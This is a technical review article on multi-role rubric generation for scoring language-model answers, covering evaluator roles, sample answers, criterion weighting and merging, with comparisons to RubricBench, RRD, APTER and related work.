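# Multi-role rubric generation for LLM judging and reward modelling

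## What a rubric-based judge is and why one evaluator may not be enough

Multi-role rubric generation is a method for scoring text written by large language models. A language model writes several lists of yes/no criteria for a question, each time instructed to take a different viewpoint, such as that of a user or a subject expert. The lists are combined, and a model checks an answer against each criterion. The resulting score can be used to rank two answers to the same question or to train another model to write better ones. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) named the method, abbreviated MRRG, in *Many Voices, One Reward*. Most of its parts are older, and the case for the method rests on a weakness in them.

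### Tasks without an answer key

Developers improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, the procedure can compare the final number with the known result, and in programming, it can run the code against tests. No such check exists for non-verifiable tasks, such as writing a letter of complaint, explaining a diagnosis or giving career advice, where many different answers would be good and no single reference answer can be used to score them.

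Human raters can score such answers, but slowly and expensively. One long-standing substitute is a reward model that learns from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard recipe. The reward model gives each answer a single number r (a "scalar"), and the probability that answer A beats answer B is

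exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 for A means it wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

The other common substitute needs no training. A developer gives a general-purpose language model the question and the answers, and asks which answer is better or asks for a mark from 1 to 10. This is cheap but has known quirks. For instance, the order of the two answers can sway the verdict, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) runs each judge twice with the order swapped and counts contradictory verdicts as errors.

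Either way, the outcome is a single number or verdict. A judge may add an explanation, but the verdict need not follow from it. This matters because the scores are not reliably right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference-based reward models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who labelled the data. Training a model on scores that favour length then produces longer answers.

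### How a rubric produces a score

Rubrics come from education, where they turn a marker's tacit sense of quality into standards that other markers can apply. For a language model, a rubric is a set of weighted criteria for one prompt, each of them a yes/no statement about an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, call such criteria "atomic": the judge answers "whether" and never "how much". A judge model takes the criteria one at a time. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

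S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In one question from *RubricBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human annotators' rubric has three criteria: the answer points out that key figures are missing, avoids calculating from guessed ones, and asks the user for them. The benchmark doesn't weight the criteria, so suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1. An answer that notes the missing rate, calculates a total at 3% anyway and then asks for the real rate meets the first and third criteria, so it scores (3 + 0 + 1) / 6, or 0.67. An answer that simply asks for the rate scores 1, and one that assumes 3% without saying so scores 0.

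Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so scores remain comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Anyone who doubts a score can check which criteria the answer lost points on. In MRRG all weights are positive, so a criterion about a fault has to be worded as something the answer avoids ("avoids unverifiable claims").

The transparency has limits. Each sₖ is still a language model's judgment, and *Autorubric* (2026) correctly describes rewards of this type as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. Fu and colleagues call their training experiments "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which stretches the term. The more serious limit is that a criterion missing from the list has no effect on S. Two answers that meet the same criteria therefore tie, even if one contains an invented fact that no criterion covers.

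### From marking scheme to training reward

For some years researchers used rubrics mainly to evaluate finished models. The largest such effort is HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. According to the survey, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, or almost ten per conversation. Few projects can afford to have experts write that many criteria.

The main step towards training came in July 2025, when Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics as the reward itself, in a paper they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They noted that the older checkable reward is a special case of the formula above, with a single criterion of weight 1, "the answer matches the known result". For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, they gave GPT-4o a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B,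 sampling 16 answers per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini to judge them. For a set of about 20,000 science prompts, they used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to write the criteria.

The relevant baseline is the same judge giving a plain mark from 1 to 10. The best rubric variant beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward in training and marked the final answers. The best variant showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark, which did better than the fixed weighted sum but is less transparent. Rubrics tailored to each prompt did better than a generic rubric used for every prompt.

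The same group also compared training methods on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. Training with the plain mark gave a score of 23.9%, and training with a mark for closeness to a reference answer gave 31.7%. Rubrics that a model wrote after seeing the reference answer gave 35.9%, about level with human-written rubrics at 34.8%. Rubrics that the model wrote without the reference gave 32.0%. So a model can write rubrics about as useful as a person's when it has a good answer to work from, but without one, its rubrics lose most of their advantage over the closeness mark. MRRG works in that harder setting, with neither reference answers nor human labels.

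Using one rubric for both evaluation and training has since become common. *Rubricon* (October 2026) generates rubrics for evaluating models, then uses the same kind of rubric as the reward to train a model on HealthBench prompts.

### What a single evaluator leaves out

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request to list and analyse the investment strategies and operating history of every company on the NASDAQ. No single reply can do this properly, because thousands of firms trade on that exchange. A model acting as one general evaluator wrote nine criteria for the request. The three with the most weight require the answer to list all the companies, describe each one's strategy and analyse each one's history. The other six concern sources, organisation, relevance, recency, language and jargon, and none of the nine addresses whether the task is feasible. The rubric generated from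 several roles gives the most weight to admitting that full coverage is impractical, offering a method instead of an exhaustive list, and avoiding claims that nobody can verify.

The single-evaluator rubric's weights add up to 19, and 9 of those points depend on covering every company. An answer that honestly declines to do so can score at most 10/19, or 0.53, while one that merely appears to the judge to cover every company can score close to 1. The other rubric's weights add up to 25. An answer that goes through the companies one by one without mentioning scope or method loses at least 9 of those points, so it can score at most 16/25, or 0.64.

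The example argues for multi-role rubrics better than it demonstrates their benefit. The sample answer presented as passing the single-evaluator rubric covers only Apple and Amazon, so a strict judge should fail it on the three most heavily weighted criteria. The sample answer that passes the multi-role rubric doesn't analyse any company and only explains how one might do so. A user could reasonably want an honest caveat followed by a sound analysis of ten firms, but none of the nine multi-role criteria in the example requires that analysis.

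A blind spot (Fu and colleagues say "dimensional blind spot") is an aspect of quality that people care about but the rubric does not test. It differs from a badly worded criterion, though the damage can look similar. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example of each: in one, a missing criterion leaves a factual error unchecked, and in the other, a criterion is so loose that an incorrect answer passes.

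Multi-role rubric generation rests on the hypothesis that a single evaluator has blind spots because human judgement is spread over different people. On this view, users look for usefulness, domain experts for correctness, and educators for clarity, evidence and safety, while a model playing one all-purpose evaluator reduces these concerns to a single habitual list. The method therefore uses several roles, by default these three plus an AI researcher and a linguist. The hypothesis needs separate support for the claim that rubrics from a single evaluator omit important things and for the claim that the single viewpoint is the reason.

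Zhang and colleagues measured these omissions in RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers. Human annotators wrote a short rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Five automatic methods of writing rubrics, run on the same prompts, recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Seven judge models picked the better answer 47–60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves, and 73–85% with the human ones. In one prompt, which closely resembles the NASDAQ request, a user wants Java code that converts SQL database queries to another system, MongoDB, and handles "all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic. The model's rubric requires completeness and particular software libraries, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted the misleading one.

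These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday prompts, since Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. The models also date from early 2026 or before. But the gap between self-written and human rubrics was at least 22 points for every judge, so the selection of hard pairs probably doesn't explain all of it.

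There is less evidence for the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics from the same model did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. This may be because a single viewpoint keeps producing the same list, but the result fits equally well with the model not knowing what people want in these cases. If the model doesn't know, giving it a new role in the prompt would change little. CheckEval, the method with the highest recovery rate, starts from broad criteria that humans wrote, so outside input does seem to help. It is unclear whether a role description counts as outside input, and finding out would require at least a direct comparison of roles with repeated single-evaluator rubrics.

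### Two meanings of "reward model"

In the broad sense, a reward model is anything that turns a prompt and an answer into a training score. The literature uses the term for two different things. A trained reward model has learned to score from data, which can be preference pairs, as in the model described earlier, or something else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, trains a smaller model to apply rubrics. Several frontier models score sample answers on each criterion, and the smaller model learns to match the median of their scores. A prompted scorer is an existing language model given instructions, with no change to its parameters.

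MRRG prompts ready-made models to write criteria and check answers against them. It does not train a reward model, despite the words "reward modeling" in the paper's full title. The reinforcement learning experiments compare the scores of several answers to the same prompt, and only the policy, meaning the model in training, is updated. A developer can therefore apply the method to a new subject without collecting preference data. However, a judge model that regularly misreads some type of criterion will keep misreading it, because no training step corrects the error.

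### The five benchmarks

Fu and colleagues test the method for both uses. JudgeBench, RewardBench 2 and PPE measure whether a scorer prefers the better answer, while BiGGen Bench and HealthBench-Hard measure how well a model answers after training.

- JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct and the other contains a subtle error, so the benchmark tests a judge's grip on facts and logic more than its taste.
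- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties domain the scorer must pick one right answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%; the ties have several valid answers and a scoring rule of their own.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It combines 16,038 human preference pairs from the public voting site Chatbot Arena with a set of answers whose correctness a program can check, and its makers compared its metrics with how people rated models after training.
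- BiGGen Bench, by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), covers nine capabilities, among them planning, safety and tool use, in 77 tasks. A language model marks the free-form answers against fine-grained criteria.
- HealthBench-Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases. The physicians' criteria carry positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, so a harmful statement can lower a score. The 32% that *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) gives for frontier models dates from the benchmark's launch and says little about current ones.

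## Choosing evaluator roles and having each one write criteria

A pooled rubric's score on these benchmarks depends first on which roles contributed to it. Researchers have assigned roles to language models for evaluation since 2023. In the early systems, the model judged the text while playing each role, but in MRRG it plays the roles only to write criteria.

### Earlier systems, in which the roles judge

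Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation*, wanted an automatic metric for news summaries that captured more than word overlap with a reference summary. They gave a GPT-3 model the article, a new summary and the reference summary, and had it vote for the better summary from the viewpoint of several roles. Three roles stayed the same for every article: a member of the general public, a critic who looks at the writing, and a news author who checks the summary against the article. The model generated four more for each article by listing likely readers. For a CNN story about a missing woman, one prompt produced readers by occupation, such as politicians and police officers, and another produced readers by how much they already knew, such as the woman's family and local residents. Wu and colleagues then grouped roles with similar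 descriptions and kept one from each group, so that near-duplicates would not vote twice.

Using roles raised the average correlation with human ratings across three sets of summaries to 0.761, from 0.636 for a plain prompt without roles. Removing the invented readers lowered it to 0.705, and removing the three fixed roles lowered it to 0.683.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) modelled its role descriptions on these and added a discussion. In the default version, two agents take turns for two rounds, and each sees what the other has written. They don't have to agree, because the verdict is a majority vote, or an average if the task calls for scores. On 80 open-ended questions, ChatGPT matched the human verdict 53.8% of the time alone and 60.0% with the discussion. GPT-4 went from 61.3% to 63.8%. With so few questions, those gains are only five more matches with the human verdict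 for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4.

Adding more roles did not keep helping. ChatEval's accuracy was highest with three or four roles and fell with five, and in the summary experiments six invented readers did no better than four. MRRG uses a similar number, five, although the limit for roles that vote may not apply to roles that write criteria.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) evaluates answers in a simulated courtroom. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the arguments, and a jury reads the transcript and votes. The five jurors have different personas: an ethics professor, an environmental activist, a social worker, a business owner and a technology entrepreneur. To test whether the choice of personas mattered, Harrasse and colleagues drew ten random juries from a pool of 50 personas. These juries agreed with human judgements 85.9% of the time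 on average, compared with 86.1% for the hand-picked jury and 82.7% for jurors without personas. Using varied personas therefore seems to matter more than which ones are chosen.

The personas also helped more on tasks such as writing, ethics and role-play, where accuracy rose by 5.7 points, than on coding, mathematics and factual questions, where it rose by 0.5. It is plausible that personas help less when there is one right answer, since viewpoints should matter less, but the size of the difference is less certain. With personas, accuracy was about 81% in each group, yet the same protocol scored 85.1% on the whole benchmark, which is impossible if the two groups make up the benchmark.

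In systems like these, a role usually affects how the model applies criteria someone else chose. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a study of bias in such panels, includes a typical prompt for a "critic". The critic must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and give a score from 1 to 10. The role adds an instruction to look for gaps, errors and biases in the other referees' evaluations.

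MRRG moves the role-play to an earlier stage. The model adopts each role once per question, before it scores any answers, and produces a list of criteria that a developer can read and edit. Because no role sees the answer under evaluation, the criteria can miss unforeseen problems that a juror reading the answer could object to. The roles also work separately, which prevents them from talking each other out of good criteria but also from correcting bad ones.

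### MRRG's five roles

Fu and colleagues wrote a template for each of the five roles. Each template is a page of fixed instructions with gaps for the question and a sample answer. It describes a persona, lists the persona's concerns and defines the weights. The following table summarizes the five templates.

| Role | Persona | Main concerns | What earns weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Someone who works with AI assistants all day and puts their output straight to use | Whether the reader can trust the answer and act on it; wasted time; follow-up questions | Failure makes the answer harmful or useless |
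| Domain expert | A senior practitioner in the subject of the question | Sound methods, precise terms, current knowledge, serious risks | A factual error, a flawed method or an irresponsible omission |
| Educator | An experienced teacher and course designer | Real understanding, well-ordered explanation, good examples, assumed knowledge | The answer creates a misconception or fails to teach |
| AI researcher | A working scientist who uses AI for literature reviews, equations and code | Correctness, genuine citations, specific claims, stated uncertainty | Technical correctness or the integrity of citations |
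| Linguist | A specialist in discourse and technical writing | Clarity, coherence, tone, ambiguity, concision | Wording that leads to misunderstanding or a wrong action |

The personas are narrower than their names suggest. The "user" is a demanding professional who resents long explanations and prefers an honest "I'm not sure" to confident nonsense. A beginner who needs long explanations, or a worried person who wants reassurance, would probably ask for different things. The educator persona may partly make up for this, but the pool has no ordinary user.

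The main text of the paper describes two roles differently from their printed templates. Fu and colleagues describe the educator as stressing evidence, communication and safety, but the template is about teaching and never mentions safety. It covers whether examples are accurate, whether the explanation builds on what the reader knows and whether the reader could solve a similar problem alone. They say that the AI researcher covers "AI-specific reasoning and model behavior", but the template describes a scientist who checks other people's claims and citations. The mismatch over safety matters more, because a developer who relied on the description would think that safety had its own role. In the printed templates, safety depends mainly on the expert's instruction to look for what could go seriously wrong and on the user's top weight for harmful answers.

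The pool also has no role for third parties, people who are affected by an answer but will never read it, such as the employee when a manager asks for a dismissal letter or the neighbour when someone asks about putting up a fence. All five roles consider whether the answer serves its reader, is correct and is well written. The older systems came closer to covering third parties. The invented readers of the CNN story included the missing woman's family, and the D3 jury includes a social worker and an environmental activist.

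The templates also contain a lot of human guidance. They list 38 concerns in total for the model to focus on, eight for each role except the AI researcher, which has six. The single-evaluator template lists none and only asks an "expert evaluator" for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. So when MRRG covers a concern that the single evaluator missed, the reason may be the change of viewpoint, or it may be that a person wrote that concern into the prompt.

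For example, four of the five templates include uncertainty. The user prefers an honest "I'm not sure", the expert asks whether the answer states its limits, the researcher's template mentions "calibration", and the linguist's has an item on hedging. Unsurprisingly, the multi-role rubric for the NASDAQ request had many criteria about scope, caveats and unverifiable claims. The role descriptions are outside input to some extent, but largely because they contain a checklist. A fairer comparison would give all 38 concerns to a single evaluator.

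### Why the pool is fixed

Fu and colleagues use the same five roles for every question. They considered choosing roles to suit each question and give four reasons for not doing so.

Their most interesting reason is that nobody can say for certain which roles are "most relevant" to a question. A language model would have to choose them, and its choice could have the blind spots the method is meant to remove. For example, a model that misses a medical risk in a question about herbal tea will not choose a pharmacist. They add that the domain expert already adapts, because the template specifies expertise that matches the question. They also believe the five roles cover the main things people care about in an answer. Finally, a small pool limits the method to five generator calls per question.

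These reasons vary in strength. The argument about blind spots also applies to the domain expert, since the model itself has to work out which field the herbal tea question belongs to. The claim that five roles cover the main concerns is an assumption, and the lack of a role for third parties counts against it. The argument about compute supports a small pool but not a fixed one, because choosing five roles afresh would take only about one more call.

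Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether choosing roles carefully helps. Wu and colleagues let the model invent readers for each article, which improved agreement with people, so a model can evidently pick somewhat useful roles. But the random juries in D3 did almost as well as the hand-picked one, which suggests that careful selection adds little. Neither result is about writing criteria. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed pool is a limitation, because a coding task and a moral question call for different experts, and they suggest generating roles for each task as future work. Their tests of the pool, which use one role at a time or leave one out, show that no single role is essential, but they do not show whether a different pool would do better.

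### Roles from occupations, stakeholders and documents

Fu and colleagues thought up their roles themselves. Other groups have tied roles to evidence about what real people want or do.

*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba Cloud, treats a role as an occupation. It covers 57 jobs in finance and uses at least 20 real documents for each, all written by people who do that job. A language model notes the working standards visible in each document and keeps those that appear in at least 60% of the occupation's documents. This captures unwritten rules. For example, brokers' research reports always include a section on risks, although the person who commissions a report rarely asks for one. The standards become criteria for every task in the occupation, and each task also has its own. The finished rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria.

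Before comparing rubrics derived from documents with rubrics written from the prompt alone, they sorted the occupations into 30 whose documents follow familiar conventions and 27 more specialised ones. In the familiar group, prompt-only rubrics did almost as well as those derived from documents, at 89.2% against 90.7%. In the specialised group, they did much worse, at 78.0% against 99.1%. A general model has apparently learned the conventions of common jobs, so asking for them is enough. Telling it that it has 15 years of experience in a specialised field is unlikely to supply conventions it never learned. MRRG's domain expert should therefore work best in fields the model already knows well.

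Standards drawn from real documents can include bad habits, because the 60% rule selects what is common in a profession. The standards also separate human from machine work only weakly. On a 100-point scale, the human documents averaged 73.7 and three AI systems scored between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping margins of error.

Another option is to ask the person who wants the work done. In *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026), a "manager" model asks a stakeholder a few clarifying questions and turns the replies into weighted criteria, which then guide the models doing the work. Training penalises long rubrics and excessive questions. Asking helps establish what this particular user wants, which MRRG has to guess. But ARCANE represents one stakeholder with one consistent set of preferences, so it doesn't help when the user and a third party want different things. There is also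 little evidence about real people, because a language model wrote the stakeholder's side of the training dialogues.

MAJ-Eval (Chen et al., 2025) extracts the main concerns from documents about a field, such as education or medicine, and creates personas that express them. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of multi-agent judges, MAJ-Eval's developers were reacting to the ad hoc way others made up personas. The system groups the personas by type of stakeholder, each group debates the text, and another agent combines the results into scores. The survey reports closer agreement with human experts than a single model achieves. As in D3, the personas judge the text themselves, so the process produces no rubric to reuse on the next answer. The first half of the procedure would still fit MRRG well, since a developer could derive roles from documents about the field and then use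 them to write criteria.

### Viewpoints and division of labour

*APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as "multi-role rubric generation and refinement", but it uses "role" in a different sense from MRRG. Its roles are steps in producing a rubric. Analysts propose requirements for a question, a consolidator merges the proposals, an auditor looks for unclear or redundant ones, and a refiner improves the wording and the weights. None of these roles represents a group of people. Without the auditor, the rubric would cover the same concerns but contain more mistakes, whereas removing MRRG's linguist could leave the rubric without criteria about language.

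In APTER, human experts supply the viewpoint. Specialists first write a framework of general criteria, 103 of them for mathematics, and physicians do the same for medicine. For each question, a model then selects the relevant entries and turns them into specific criteria. Each criterion keeps the number of its original entry, so a developer can see that a model in training keeps failing on, say, safety constraints across hundreds of different questions. MRRG writes new criteria for every question without a common numbering, which makes them flexible but hard to tally across questions. APTER's framework is less flexible, because a concern the specialists left out can't enter any rubric until they revise the framework.

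A developer could combine the two kinds of role, with several viewpoints supplying the criteria and an auditor checking them afterwards. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, uses "debate" only for agents that exchange arguments over several rounds, and excludes those that only pass work along. Neither APTER nor MRRG is a debate in this sense, because APTER's models only pass work along and MRRG's roles never see each other's criteria.

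### What each role writes

All five templates require atomic criteria, phrased as questions that start with "Does the response...", and forbid any that are vague, compound or trivially true. "Does the response show an understanding of the topic?" is too vague, and "Does the response give the price and the delivery date?" is compound, since an answer might give only one of them. Each criterion has a weight of 3 for a core need, 2 for a significant issue or 1 for polish. The model must return the list without any explanation, so a reader can't see why a role chose its criteria.

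The templates allow up to ten criteria per role. In practice each role writes three to seven, so the five roles together write 15 to 35. The multi-role rubrics that Fu and colleagues print as examples have only nine and ten criteria, so they are probably extracts.

The same call produces each criterion and its weight, on the argument that the role that thought of a criterion can best judge its importance. That is reasonable within a role, but weights from different roles aren't comparable, because the table above gives five different definitions of weight 3. The score formula treats a linguist's 3 (the wording could mislead someone) the same as an educator's 3 (the answer fails to teach). The model also seems to give high weights too freely when it plays a specialist. In the NASDAQ example, seven of the nine multi-role criteria have weight 3, compared with three of the nine from the single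 evaluator. If nearly every criterion is weighted as a core need, the weights barely affect the score.

For example, a tenant might write: "My landlord is keeping my $900 deposit over a carpet stain that was there when I moved in. Write an email asking for it back." Following the templates, the five roles might produce these 16 criteria, each beginning with "Does the response".

| Role | Criterion | Weight |
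|---|---|---|
| User | contain a complete email that needs only names and dates? | 3 |
| User | ask for the full $900? | 3 |
| User | give the landlord a date by which to reply? | 2 |
| User | limit any advice outside the email to two sentences? | 1 |
| Domain expert | state that the stain was there before the tenant moved in? | 3 |
| Domain expert | refer to proof of the carpet's earlier condition, such as photos or an inspection report? | 3 |
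| Domain expert | tell the tenant that deposit rules differ from state to state? | 2 |
| Educator | avoid implying that landlords may never deduct money for stains? | 3 |
| Educator | explain to the tenant why proof from the move-in date matters? | 2 |
| Educator | tell the tenant what to do if the landlord refuses? | 2 |
| AI researcher | avoid citing a specific law when the tenant's state is unknown? | 3 |
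| AI researcher | avoid claiming that the tenant has proof that the request does not mention? | 3 |
| AI researcher | mark the details that the tenant still has to supply? | 1 |
| Linguist | state exactly how much money the tenant wants back? | 3 |
| Linguist | avoid wording that could read as an admission of damage? | 3 |
| Linguist | keep a polite tone throughout? | 2 |

The roles contribute different criteria. A single evaluator would probably ask for a complete and polite email that mentions the $900 and the stain. It might well not check for a made-up statute or an accidental admission, either of which could hurt the tenant in a dispute.

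The list also has problems typical of pooled rubrics. The user and the linguist both want the email to state the sum of money, though they word it differently, so an email that leaves it out loses points twice. The user wants at most two sentences of advice, while the expert and the educator together want three separate pieces. The expert wants the email to refer to proof, but the AI researcher objects if it claims proof that the tenant hasn't mentioned. An email can satisfy both by asking the landlord to check the move-in inspection report, if there was one, but a less careful email will fail one of them.

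The landlord is a third party, and only the list's request for politeness protects the landlord's interests. A polite email that falsely accused the landlord of faking the stain could meet all 16 criteria. A role representing the landlord might add "ask the landlord for evidence of the damage", which would be fairer and would probably help the tenant too.

### Showing the generator a sample answer

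Each MRRG template includes the question and one sample answer from the same model that writes the criteria. Such samples can make a bigger difference than most other design choices.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B write rubrics either from the prompt alone or after reading eight sample answers. The same models then chose between pairs of answers, both with the rubrics and, for comparison, without any.

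| Model and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the prompt alone | Rubric with sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1-405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics generated from the prompt alone made the judge worse every time, by at least ten points, and on JudgeBench they took it below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because ties don't count as correct, and they become common when the criteria are so general that both answers meet all of them. Adding the samples raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points, presumably because they show the generator what answers to the question look like and where they differ. Even so, the judge did slightly better with no rubric in three of the four rows, the exception being the 66.8% for GPT-4o on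 JudgeBench.

When Fu and colleagues added a single sample answer to their single-evaluator prompt, accuracy rose by 3 to 13 points for all five models on all three benchmarks. MRRG is always given a sample, so part of its improvement over a single evaluator without one comes from the sample rather than the roles. The better comparison is with a single evaluator that is also given a sample, which they report too. They don't report results for MRRG without a sample, so we don't know how much of its performance depends on one.

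The source of the samples matters too. Shen and colleagues tested this on their full method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which also splits broad criteria into finer ones. GPT-4o wrote the criteria in every test. The best version of RRD scored 73.3% on JudgeBench with samples from both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 72.4% with Gemini's samples alone. It scored only 62.3% with GPT-4o's own samples, and 60.3% when those were mixed with samples from the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B. MRRG also gives the generator only its own output, as in the test that scored 62.3%. The comparison isn't exact, because RRD also uses the samples to decide which criteria to split.

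Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit of Gemini's answers to diverse styles of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger model and its answers were more often right. On JudgeBench, a good sample can therefore serve, in effect, as a reference answer. The RRD prompt forbids criteria that answer the question, but it also recommends criteria that contain the necessary facts, such as "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". For a multiple-choice question about the law of evidence, one of the finished criteria nearly restates one of the ten options. This explanation would also fit the earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that model-written rubrics lose much of their value without a reference answer. If it is right, strong samples should help less with requests like the tenant's email, where there is no correct answer for the criteria to reveal.

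### Criteria that fit only the sample

A generator that has just read an answer may write criteria about that answer instead of about the question. Shen and colleagues warn that repeated splitting can produce criteria that follow "stylistic quirks" of the samples, and one of their examples shows this. A user asks for the shortest possible sales email about speeding up websites. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 and rewards an analogy, a case study, statistics, a free audit, an outline of the process and an offer of a chat or a video. Its only remaining criterion on brevity sets no limit. Each item may well have appeared in some good sample, but the user did not ask for most of them, and a short email could not include them all.

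MRRG doesn't split criteria, so its lists can't grow in this way. But it relies on a single sample, and its instructions are inconsistent about how to use it. The single-evaluator template includes a warning that the sample is for reference only and that the criteria must suit any answer. The role templates omit this warning, and the AI researcher's template nearly contradicts it by requiring criteria "grounded in the specific query and response" that refer to concrete claims or omissions where possible.

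Suppose the sample email to the landlord states that the law requires a reply within 14 days. The AI researcher might then ask, "Does the response give a source for the 14-day deadline?" This is a fair objection to the sample, but another email might sensibly mention no legal deadline, and a strict judge would have to mark it down for not giving a source. The judge model is given one criterion and one answer at a time, so it has no information that the criterion was written about a different email. The criterion "avoid stating a legal deadline without a source" would catch the same fault without penalizing the second email.

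The generator can also plan an answer instead of using a sample. The baseline prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has the model identify the task and its constraints, sketch what a strong answer would cover, list the most likely failures and then write four to seven criteria. The sketch has no phrasing or layout for the criteria to copy. But it comes from the same model, so a generator that doesn't know that deposit rules vary between states will omit this from both the sketch and the rubric.

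## Merging and weighting the criteria

After the five roles write their lists, MRRG combines the lists without another model call. When several roles raise the same concern, Fu and colleagues treat the repetition as a sign of importance, while Shen and colleagues treat it as double counting.

### How MRRG combines the lists

MRRG joins the five lists end to end, starting with the user's, and deletes any criterion whose text exactly matches an earlier one. The earlier copy keeps its original weight. MRRG keeps all other criteria, including paraphrases and ones that conflict with each other.

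Near-duplicate criteria therefore act as extra weight. In the example of the tenant's email, the 16 weights add up to 39. Leaving out the sum of money, which both the user and the linguist check, lowers the score by 6/39, or 15%, while citing an invented law lowers it by only 3/39, or 8%. If a developer merged the two criteria about money, each fault would lower the score by 3/36.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for not merging near-duplicate criteria. A model that merges criteria has to judge which ones are redundant, and its biases could enter the rubric. They also argue that when several roles independently ask for similar things, the agreement can signal importance, and merging would erase that signal.

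The rule doesn't follow this second argument consistently. If the user and the linguist phrase a criterion identically, MRRG deletes one copy and their agreement isn't counted, though it would be if the wording differed by one word. The deletion step exists partly because models sometimes repeat a criterion within one role's list, but it also removes copies that come from different roles. Order also affects the weight. If the user's copy comes first with weight 1 and the linguist's has weight 3, the weight stays at 1.

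Exact matching can also miss most of the repetition. *ARCO* (2026), a method that writes rubrics for the individual steps of an AI agent's work, includes two examples from a question-answering task. The generator wrote seven identical criteria for one step and seven wordings of a single theme for another. MRRG's rule would reduce the first set to one criterion but keep all seven in the second.

Agreement between roles is also weaker evidence than agreement between people. All five lists come from one model that has read the same sample answer, and four of the five templates mention uncertainty, so several roles are likely to ask for caveats whatever the question. Even separate models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9%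 of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of similar skill would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli studied verdicts rather than criteria, but five roles played by one model are unlikely to be more independent than nine different models.

A role's influence also depends on how many criteria it writes and how much weight it gives them. A role with seven criteria of weight 3 contributes 21 points to the total, and a role with three criteria of weight 2 contributes 6. Scaling each role's weights to the same sum would prevent this, but MRRG doesn't do so.

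### The test of merging by a language model

Fu and colleagues compared their rule with a version in which a language model merges the lists. They prompted the model to keep only the clearest of any criteria that describe the same thing, and to give it the highest of their weights. If two criteria contradict each other, the model must delete both, and it should return no more than 20 criteria in total.

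| Model | RewardBench 2, exact matching | RewardBench 2, model merges | JudgeBench, exact matching | JudgeBench, model merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2% | 46.2% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 52.7% | 56.9% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 65.1% | 57.1% |

Merging also lowered the scores of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models by more than 12 points on both benchmarks. Fu and colleagues suggest that merging removes useful criteria from individual roles and suppresses legitimate differences between them.

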